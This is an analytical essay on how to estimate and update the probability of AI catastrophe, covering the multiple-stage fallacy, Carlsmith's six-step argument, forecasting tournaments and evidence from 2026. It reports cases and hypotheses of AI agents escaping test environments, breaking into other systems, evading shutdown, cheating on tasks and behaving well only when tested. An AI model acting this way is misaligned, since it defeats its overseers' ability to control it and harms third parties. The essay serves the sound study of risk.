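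Yudkowsky blames three habits. Forecasters don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding, they forget there may be other routes to the same result, and they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Because of this last habit, adding enough stages can make anything look unlikely. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares calculates that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for *n* steps, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares suspects that it came mostly from the method.

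Estimating the chance of each step without updating on earlier steps can cause a very large error. Imagine six safeguards run by institutions that are equally likely to be all competent or all incompetent. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time if the institutions are competent and 90% of the time if they are not, so its overall chance of failing is 50%. Multiplying that chance across all six gives 1.6%. But the first failure is strong evidence of incompetence, which raises the chance of a second failure to 82%, and with each further failure the chance of the next gets closer to 90%. The correct chance that all six fail is 27%.

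Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and included a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives nearly the same overall probability. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. In reply to Soares, he argued that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. For example, it would be wrong to treat as a single uncertain event being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery. A forecaster who guesses the overall probability directly can easily overlook how much has to happen.

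Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, and that he wanted to see more cases of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. His request is fair, because one election can't show that a method is biased, and Silver may simply have misjudged Trump.

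A survey by Alex Bates for *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives some direct evidence. He asked 42 people from the AI risk community for the probability that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe if AGI were built, and for the probability of each of six steps leading to that outcome. Their average overall estimate was 23.2%, while multiplying their average estimates for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

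Estimating in steps gave an answer a fifth to a quarter lower. Yudkowsky predicted a difference in this direction, but it is far too small to explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. Some of the difference may also come from averaging people's answers rather than from bias. If one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each, the products of their own answers average 41%, but multiplying their average answers gives only 25%. The sample was also small, and many participants had probably heard of the fallacy.

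### Many routes to ruin

Soares also thinks Carlsmith should have multiplied the probabilities of the conditions for survival, not those for catastrophe. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% because survival requires so much to go right. He argues that a leading developer needs enough time to make its system safe, its researchers have to notice every lethal problem in advance, and its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, all without anyone leaking the technology. Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions gives a small chance of survival.

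Eli Lifland makes a similar complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He objects that Carlsmith asks whether we will avoid a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a situation where catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. He thinks this makes readers' estimates of the risk too low.

A claim is *disjunctive* if any one of several routes is enough to make it true. Listing routes can inflate a probability just as listing steps can shrink it, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten independent routes to ruin with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%. But if all ten depend on one condition, so that either all of them lead to ruin or none does, the total is 10%. The example of the six safeguards also works in reverse. If survival requires all six to work, and each has a 50% chance, the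 chance of survival is 27%, rather than the 1.6% it would be if they were independent.

Soares accepts this. He says the requirements are correlated because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that lengthening the list cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He remains pessimistic because governments handled the coronavirus pandemic badly. In their exchange over the report, Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. He also thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and close international cooperation. Soares agreed it might, but he expects few disasters of that size, because an AI that could do that much damage would probably soon be able to kill everyone.

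These disagreements are about how people react to warnings and how suddenly AI becomes unstoppable. Writing the argument as a list of steps or as a list of routes can't settle them, but each format can make one answer feel more natural, so it is worth trying both.

### Steps that the argument leaves out

Sceptics think the published arguments rely on steps they do not list. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace sets out the usual argument and looks for weaknesses in it. The argument's first premise is that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, which some versions take for granted. In a comment on Soares's post, titotal objected that the post treats a rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without listing it as a premise.

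Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger answered that evolution never selected human brains for science, so machines that people deliberately build for science should be able to do far better. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go against itself and in about three days surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about the game. But Go has a few fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games in a day. Taking over the world would require factories, experiments and the cooperation or defeat of other people, and Carlsmith notes that some of this takes time no matter how intelligent the planner is.

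Adding a missing step lowers the total probability only if the existing steps don't already cover it. If Carlsmith had left out two requirements with a 70% chance each, his 5.1% would fall to 2.5%. But his disempowerment step already includes the AI's ability to overcome resistance. Someone who splits that step in two should choose probabilities that still multiply to 40%, such as 80% and 50%. Someone whose total falls every time they divide a step is making the mistake Yudkowsky described.

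The total also leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, such as when developers release a power-seeking system by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these. He didn't try to cover catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI they control.

### Bates's 1.6%

The headline figure in Bates's essay is 1.6%, which is not one of the survey averages. To get it, he treated the range of answers to each step as uncertainty about the world. His model picked one respondent's answer to each step at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%. One very low answer makes a product tiny, and no high answer can make up for it, because a probability can't go above 100%. Bates then summarised the results with a geometric mean, a kind of average in which very small results count heavily.

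He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. That may follow from his model, but it doesn't mean we should act as though the risk were 1.6%.

Suppose an argument has four steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are 16 equally likely combinations. The median risk is 0.8%, so most combinations are fairly safe, but in one of them the risk is 66%. The mean is 6.25%, nearly eight times the median. Multiplying four steps of 50% each gives the same 6.25%, so uncertainty about the steps lowered the median without changing the mean.

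The mean is the right average for a single decision. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be sound, with a 0.01% chance of collapsing under a lorry, or cracked, with a 20% chance. A driver who has to cross without knowing which faces a 10% risk. Bates's kind of average would give about 0.5%, which badly underestimates the danger. If the draws are independent, the mean for his survey should be close to the 18.7% found by multiplying the average answers. A critic who worked from his published results put it at 9.65%, which is still six times his headline figure.

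The range of possible risks does matter if the driver can inspect the bridge first. Bates makes the same point about AI and wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. His method has another weakness. It combines one person's answer to one step with another person's answer to the next, so it loses any connection between the steps, such as the shared incompetence in the safeguards example.

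### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Even a careful calculation assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report might put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the overall probability of disaster is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

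One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Even if its calculations are correct, an argument can fail because its model leaves out something important or its underlying theory is wrong.

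The formula can raise or lower a probability. Suppose someone argues that AI is safe and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that their argument is wrong, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, the probability is about 0.05%, or 500 times their figure. Suppose instead that an argument, if sound, implies a 90% chance of catastrophe. If it has an even chance of being sound, and we would otherwise put the risk at 1%, the formula gives 45.5%.

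P(X | not A) is usually the hardest part to estimate. An argument for catastrophe can be wrong and catastrophe can still happen for another reason, so if the argument fails, we should return to what we would have believed without it, not to zero. This fallback has little effect on the 90% argument, where raising it from 1% to 10% moves the answer only from 45.5% to 50%. It matters much more for the safety argument, where lowering it from 5% to 0.1% cuts the answer from 0.05% to about 0.001%.

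A second argument helps if it could be right even when the first is wrong. If two independent safety arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. But arguments about AI that seem separate often share assumptions about how future systems will work, so they may all fail together.

A reader can also count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith felt that very specific stories about the future are generally wrong, and he had already tried to account for this in the probabilities he gave each step. Halving his 5% estimate for the same reason would make it too low.

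### When you can't find the flaw

Many people can't say what is wrong with an argument for AI catastrophe but still don't believe it. Scott Alexander defends this response in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He thinks the skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument can be dangerous. When he read unorthodox accounts of ancient history, he found them completely convincing, then found the rebuttals equally convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He realised that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, and that he was better off keeping his original view and trusting the mainstream.

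Failing to find a flaw in an argument is stronger evidence that the argument is true when the reader usually finds the flaws in false ones. Suppose a reader fails to refute 95% of true arguments and 80% of false but well-made ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, and by Bayes' rule a credence of 5% rises to 6%. For a specialist who also fails to refute 95% of true arguments but only 10% of the false ones, the ratio is 9.5, and a credence of 5% rises to 33%.

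This gives people a reason to learn the subject or to be modest about it, but not to dismiss it. A reader who can't judge arguments for catastrophe can't judge arguments for safety either, and shouldn't accept whichever is more comforting. Alexander's habit works best in fields with a settled mainstream view to fall back on, such as ancient history, but specialists' probability estimates for AI catastrophe differ by factors of thousands.

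The forecaster Nuño Sempere adds that the arguments we hear are a biased sample. A small community of intelligent people has spent years working out arguments that AI will be catastrophic, but no community has put the same effort into the other side, because people who find the idea absurd mostly work on other things. He notes that Christian apologists also have answers ready for every common objection, so a newcomer tends to lose the debate whether or not the apologists are right. He put the probability of doom by 2070 at around 10% and thought 80% was simply wrong.

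Carlsmith saw the same problem in his own case. He discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom had come together because they worried about it. He tried to correct for this but found it difficult.

Selection doesn't make an argument false, however. Defenders of evolution have also prepared answers to every common objection, and they are right. Both sides now have some motive to search for arguments, since AI companies and their investors would gain a great deal from a convincing argument that their products are safe. The sensible correction is to give little weight to how many arguments each side has or who wins a debate, and more weight to the steps that one has checked oneself or that hostile experts have tried to refute.

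### Near-certainty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This is one of the boldest conclusions drawn from argument alone. Developers grow an AI's aims through training rather than writing them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting aims to differ from the intended ones in ways that become disastrous once the system is powerful enough. Such a system, they argue, would have uses for the resources that people need to live and would win any conflict with us, and we would not get a second try.

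The claim is conditional, which makes it easier to defend. Someone who is 95% confident in it, but sees an even chance that governments will stop superintelligence from being built, is only 47.5% confident that this kind of extinction will happen.

High confidence can be reasonable even without a long chain of reasoning. Anyone can be almost certain that a particular lottery ticket will lose, because nearly all possible outcomes are losing ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a similarly small share of the aims an AI could have are compatible with human survival. We can also predict that the best chess program will beat a human even if we don't know which moves it will play, so the lack of a detailed account of how an AI would win is only a weak objection to predicting that it would.

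The support is strongest for the claim that AI could become far more capable than people. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists several advantages that machines could have, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that many of them would each be enough, so this part of the argument needs only one of those to hold. But it doesn't show that the AI's aims would be wrong. The comparison with a lottery is weaker there, because developers don't draw aims at random. They choose the training, test the results and try again. They may still fail, as Carlsmith fears, but how often they will fail depends on how training works, which can't be learned by counting possible aims.

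Reaching 95% also requires very high confidence in every part of the argument. If the case has three steps, each needs to be above 98%. If we put the risk at 99% when the argument is sound and 10% when it isn't, we have to be more than 95% sure that it is sound. Hospital staff make mistakes in one or two of every hundred doses, even though anyone can check the arithmetic. It is hard to see how an argument about the aims of machines that nobody has built could have less than a 5% chance of being wrong, especially when informed critics have examined it and still disagree. Soares himself allows some chance that his whole model is "way off-base".

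A reader can reject near-certainty and still put a high probability on the claim that building superintelligence with today's methods would kill everyone. For example, a reader might give the argument for this claim only a 20% chance of being sound, and put the risk at 95% if it is sound and 5% if it isn't. That reader should put the overall risk at 23%.

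## Which observations should move an estimate

A reader who has settled on a figure such as 23% still has to decide which news should change it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change once evidence arrives. It also limits how much change a person can expect beforehand, because today's credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, each weighted by its probability. For any observation E:

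credence now = P(E) × credence if E happens + P(not E) × credence if E doesn't happen

Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and the chance that an AI agent will seriously resist a shutdown by 2030 at 50%. Their estimates of catastrophe with and without such an incident must then average 1%. If an incident would raise their estimate to 2%, the absence of one by 2030 must lower it to zero. An incident can't raise it above 2%, because the estimate without one would then have to be negative. If they know that an incident would raise their estimate to 10%, their estimate should already be at least 5%.

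Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their estimate of a claim's probability will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. An unlikely observation can move an estimate further than an expected one can. For example, an observation with a 1-in-20 chance of happening could raise an estimate from 1% to as much as 20%.

People can still predict the likely direction of a change in their estimate. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election expects the morning paper to make them slightly surer. The 1% chance of a 99-point fall balances the 99% chance of a one-point rise.

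### Worry that people can see coming

Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk*, written soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, describes people who weren't worried about AI, tried a better model and became much more worried. Their increased worry makes sense if the model surprised them, but many had expected AI to improve quickly and could have worried in advance.

Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". They expect to put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 42%. But while GPT-6 is still an abstraction, the same person might say 10%, because nothing about it frightens them yet. He compares them to soldiers who know that the trenches will be terrible but don't feel it until they arrive.

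He thinks he made this mistake himself. He gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the systems that could cause it would arrive, which implied only about an 8% risk if they did. On reflection, he expected that machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him much more than an 8% risk would.

The limits are tightest for very low credences. If someone shares David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% and an impressive new model raises it to 1%, they should have thought beforehand that there was less than a 1-in-50,000 chance of seeing anything so worrying. If they expected the model to be that good, its quality can't justify the change. Similarly, if someone is waiting for academic approval, would go above 1% after a paper in *Nature*, and sees a 10% chance of one appearing, they should already be above 0.1%. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom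 must likewise see less than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

Some people can reasonably expect to become more worried, but only by a limited amount. In an example that Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign a mile ahead confirming this. The passengers will probably see no sign, which should raise their estimate to 10% but no higher, because a missing sign isn't evidence about the waterfall's size. Similarly, a person who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, should expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches.

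The rule assumes the later estimate will be better informed. A nervous flyer who knows they will panic on the plane has no reason to raise their estimate of the crash risk before boarding. A person whose old estimate was too low should correct it, even if the change makes their past self look inconsistent. Carlsmith recommends just saying "oops" in such cases, and he more than doubled his own estimate.

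### Looking for questions that would narrow the gap

If observations are going to settle the dispute about AI risk, the two sides should be able to name some in advance. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked 22 people who strongly disagreed to try. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI before 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety and generalist researchers, whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%.

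Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment in comfortable conditions would not count, so the figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said their reason was how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk. By the end, each group could explain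 the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the gap.

The main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change the credences of people who disagree. Participants and organisers produced about 250 candidate questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Every two weeks the organisers chose about 11 of the most promising, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would then estimate the risk to be. The organisers used the averaging rule to work out what each person's estimate of the risk should be after a "no".

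They scored the questions in two ways. A question's *value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate, allowing for how likely each answer is. Its *value of discrimination* is how much closer together two people can expect to be once they know the answer. These are the median estimates for five of the questions:

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
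|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI able to replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
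| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

(The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always obey the averaging rule.)

The question that did most to narrow the gap between the groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading systems had all three abilities "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the median pair of participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. A "yes" would barely change Blake's estimate but would raise Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap. A "no" would lower Yael's to 19.4%. Since both thought "no" more likely, they could expect the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or a little over one percentage point.

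So the crux reduces disagreement mainly by reassuring the concerned group if nothing happens. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate only from 0.1% to 1%, and that sceptic gave "yes" just a 1% chance. The averaging rule makes this kind of result hard to avoid. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%, and if two people both expected a question to bring their estimates closer, their estimates would already be closer.

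For both the concerned group and the sceptics, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would become far less worried if alignment researchers changed their minds, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. Some popular questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing before AI systems are deployed.

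A longer-range question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI productive enough to cause the boom would be dangerous, and others that a boom would mean people had learned to control AI.

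### Agreement over a thousand years

The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer on longer horizons and a wider set of bad outcomes. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy.

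The two groups spread that risk very differently over time. The concerned group assigned 35% to the period before 2100, 3% to the following century and 1% to the time after that. The sceptics assigned 7.6%, 12% and 20% to the same periods. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

This is only partial agreement, because a 30% chance of some very bad outcome over a millennium is a different claim from a 20% chance of existential catastrophe this century. But it shows that many sceptics did not dismiss the danger, though they doubted that AI could gain physical power quickly, that it would want to kill everyone, and that people would fail to respond in time. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these views are.

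Most of the questions run until 2030. AI systems have since proved long-standing open conjectures, which appears to settle the question about novel mathematics as a "yes". The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did. Both groups' forecasts implied that this result, one of the most impressive developments in AI since 2023, would barely change their disagreement about catastrophe.

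The question about evaluators is harder to judge. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes a series of disclosures by several companies that their AI agents had escaped test settings and broken into other organisations' systems. These disclosures are relevant to the same abilities, but the question requires an evaluator to conclude that leading systems have all three.

The participants appear under aliases, so outsiders can't easily check who has changed their mind since. Nate Soares is one of the five named alignment researchers, and nothing in the book he published with Yudkowsky in 2025 suggests that he has halved his estimate.

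### Evidence from 2026

News about AI can be evidence about how soon powerful systems will arrive, whether developers can control them, or how institutions behave when something goes wrong. A single event can raise the estimate through its bearing on one of these questions and lower it through its bearing on another.

METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measurement was a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR tentatively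 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers can't examine it, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

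Suppose a person thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing this much acceleration by now if catastrophe is coming, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 10% estimate of catastrophe to about 14%. Someone who expected the acceleration in either case should hardly change their estimate. The same finding supports explosive growth about as much as it supports catastrophe, though faster progress also leaves less time to make each system safe.

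Acceleration is also different from present danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The failure is worrying evidence about control, and the decision to shelve the model is reassuring evidence about institutions. Suppose a leading model had an 80% chance of failing such tests by now if catastrophe is likely, and a 50% chance if it is unlikely. Suppose also that a company would shelve a failed model 40% of the time in the first case and 70%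 in the second. The chance of both events is then 32% if catastrophe is likely and 35% if it isn't. The ratio is 0.91, which lowers a 10% credence that catastrophe is likely to just over 9%. Counting only the failure would give a ratio of 1.6 and raise the credence to 15%.

Tests of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks can also give evidence about control. Suppose one of the most capable models cheated in very few runs, while some weaker models cheated in more than half. More capable models would then not always cheat more. If the capable model's low rate had a 30% chance of appearing when catastrophe is likely and a 45% chance when it is unlikely, seeing it would lower a 10% credence that catastrophe is likely to about 7%.

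There are two reasons to move the estimate less than that. A capable model might recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make low rates almost as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. And if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the worst scores matter more than the best. The wide spread in this imagined case would still suggest that developers' choices greatly affect how models behave.

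The disclosures that Futrelle describes are stronger evidence about control than about catastrophe. He compares them to cockroaches, since seeing one usually means there are many more, and it is reasonable to infer that many incidents go unreported. But companies that look hard for problems and publish what they find also produce more disclosures, so a summer of alarming reports could come from either a careful industry or a careless one. Several disclosures that share a cause, such as a weakness in how companies isolate their tests, are little more evidence than one.

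The percentages in these examples are guesses, and a reader can replace them. No plausible replacements would make this evidence strong enough to move someone from 0.1% to 10%, which needs a combined ratio of 111.

### Evidence that comes too late

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. It reflects several fundamental debates that remain open, and he expects that better evidence won't settle them before it is too late to change course. He therefore wants a pause in AI development now, although how much confidence a pause requires is a separate question.

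Unresolved debates alone wouldn't justify an estimate of 50%, just as ignorance about volcanoes doesn't justify 5%. But Irving also gives a mechanism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks an AI system could kill everyone with four kinds of skill: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He considers these very close to what companies already train for.

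*Will there be warning shots?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that warnings might never become decisive. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, and systems weak enough to be safe may never do anything unambiguously alarming. People also get used to each small step, so an escape attempt slightly more competent than the last is no longer news. Evidence from weaker systems may stop applying once AI is capable enough to fool the people who check its work.

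If they are right, years without disaster are weak evidence of safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example about nuclear escalation, comparing a theory that each new weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike with a theory that the chance is zero. Someone who starts with equal confidence in both and sees three deliveries pass without a strike should lower their confidence in the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. But small changes add up, and after 50 deliveries without a strike, that confidence would be down to about 27%.

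A theory that makes no clear predictions can be made to fit any result. Its supporters can read misbehaviour by models as failing alignment, good behaviour as hidden aims, and an absence of events as a sign that the disaster will be sudden. If an observation is equally likely whether a claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation doesn't support the claim. The claim may still be true, but its credence must then come entirely from the prior and the argument. Carlsmith recalls hearing someone say they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", which violates the averaging rule. If there is an even chance that the next model will misbehave in tests, and misbehaviour would raise a person's credence from 10% to 14%, good behaviour has to lower it to 6%, so that the average stays at 10%.

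Irving can accept this, because he can expect decisive evidence to come late and still let weaker evidence move his estimate in both directions. If someone expects no warnings at all, the incidents of 2026 count against that part of their theory, even if they make AI look more dangerous. Sceptics also have to let evidence change their estimates. Someone who dismisses every incident as an artefact of testing and treats every quiet month as proof of safety has stopped learning from evidence. Both sides can guard against this by writing down, before the next model is tested, which results would raise or lower their estimate, and by how much.

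## What an expert's credentials are evidence of

Most people never test an AI model themselves. They rely on experts to tell them what the tests found and what the results mean, and the experts disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two rival experts without becoming one. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
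- how many other experts agree with each of them
- appraisals by people qualified to judge them, including degrees, jobs and prizes
- interests and biases that might distort their views
- their track records

He thought track records might be the best evidence, but nobody has a track record on human extinction.

Goldman mainly uses "expert" to mean someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. In a weaker sense he also describes, an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers think of it but may have drawn the wrong conclusion. On AI catastrophe, we can identify experts only in the weaker sense. Nate Soares and David Thorstad both know the arguments well, but their estimates from Carlsmith's six steps differ by a factor of about three million, so at least one of them must be very far from the truth.

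Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can do what Goldman hopes. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that checking the reliability of rival experts won't reliably lead a layperson to a better judgement. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts have much the same biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This is a good reason not to simply adopt an AI researcher's estimate of extinction, which is a judgement under extreme uncertainty, but a much weaker reason to doubt the same researcher's account of how a model behaved in a test.

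### An eminent outsider looks at the arguments

Goldman separates the statements in an expert's argument that only specialists can check from those that anyone can check. It takes a specialist to judge whether a training method gives a system the aims its developers want, but anyone can see whether a forecast has a date, or whether one side keeps answering objections while the other ignores them. Goldman takes consistently answering objections that the other side ignores as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a skilled debater can seem better informed than they are. Nuño Sempere pointed out that a community that has spent years preparing its answers will also tend to win debates whether or not it is right.

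Timothy Gowers can follow a difficult argument as well as almost anyone, but he says he is not an expert on AI. In 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He asked Gowers, an earlier winner, to join the scientific advisory panel of his new institute. Gowers agreed, partly because he didn't know how worried he should be about AI.

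He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. That was why he had avoided the question and put off reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. When he finally read it, he finished it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected.

Gowers's Fields Medal is strong evidence that he would notice a gap in a proof, but weak evidence that he understands how training shapes an AI's aims, which is a large part of what the experts disagree about. He used to rely on quick objections and is now unsure, which suggests that those objections are weak, especially since he had a motive to keep believing them. But his change of mind doesn't help us choose between a 1% risk and a 30% risk.

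### Which skills are relevant

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that he and Bengio were among 22 researchers who warned in a joint paper in September 2026 that losing control of AI could, in the most extreme case, lead to human extinction. LeCun has dismissed such fears for years. The award shows that all three understood neural networks early and well, but we can't use it to decide which of them is right about extinction.

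Assessing Carlsmith's argument requires several kinds of knowledge. People who build AI are probably the best judges of whether powerful planning systems will be possible. Economists know more about the incentives to use them, and safety researchers know more about how hard it is to control the systems' goals. Security specialists can judge whether a hostile system could do a trillion dollars of damage before anyone stopped it. Whether governments would then respond well is a question about politics, and whether disempowerment would destroy most of the future's value is largely a question of ethics. Good forecasters know how to turn uncertain evidence into probabilities, but most have practised on much shorter-range questions, and none of these groups has demonstrated skill at predicting extinction.

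An expert's opinion should count most on the steps of an argument they know about. A reader might accept AI researchers' view of what machines will soon be able to do and security specialists' view of how well people could defend themselves, and reach an estimate that neither group would give. On explosive growth, an AI researcher may know how soon machines could do most office work, but an economist is more likely to know how long firms took to reorganise around earlier machines.

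Different kinds of expert sometimes agree. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups expect AI to do serious harm, so disagreements about extinction must come mainly from different views of how likely a serious accident is to end humanity.

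### What a warning is worth

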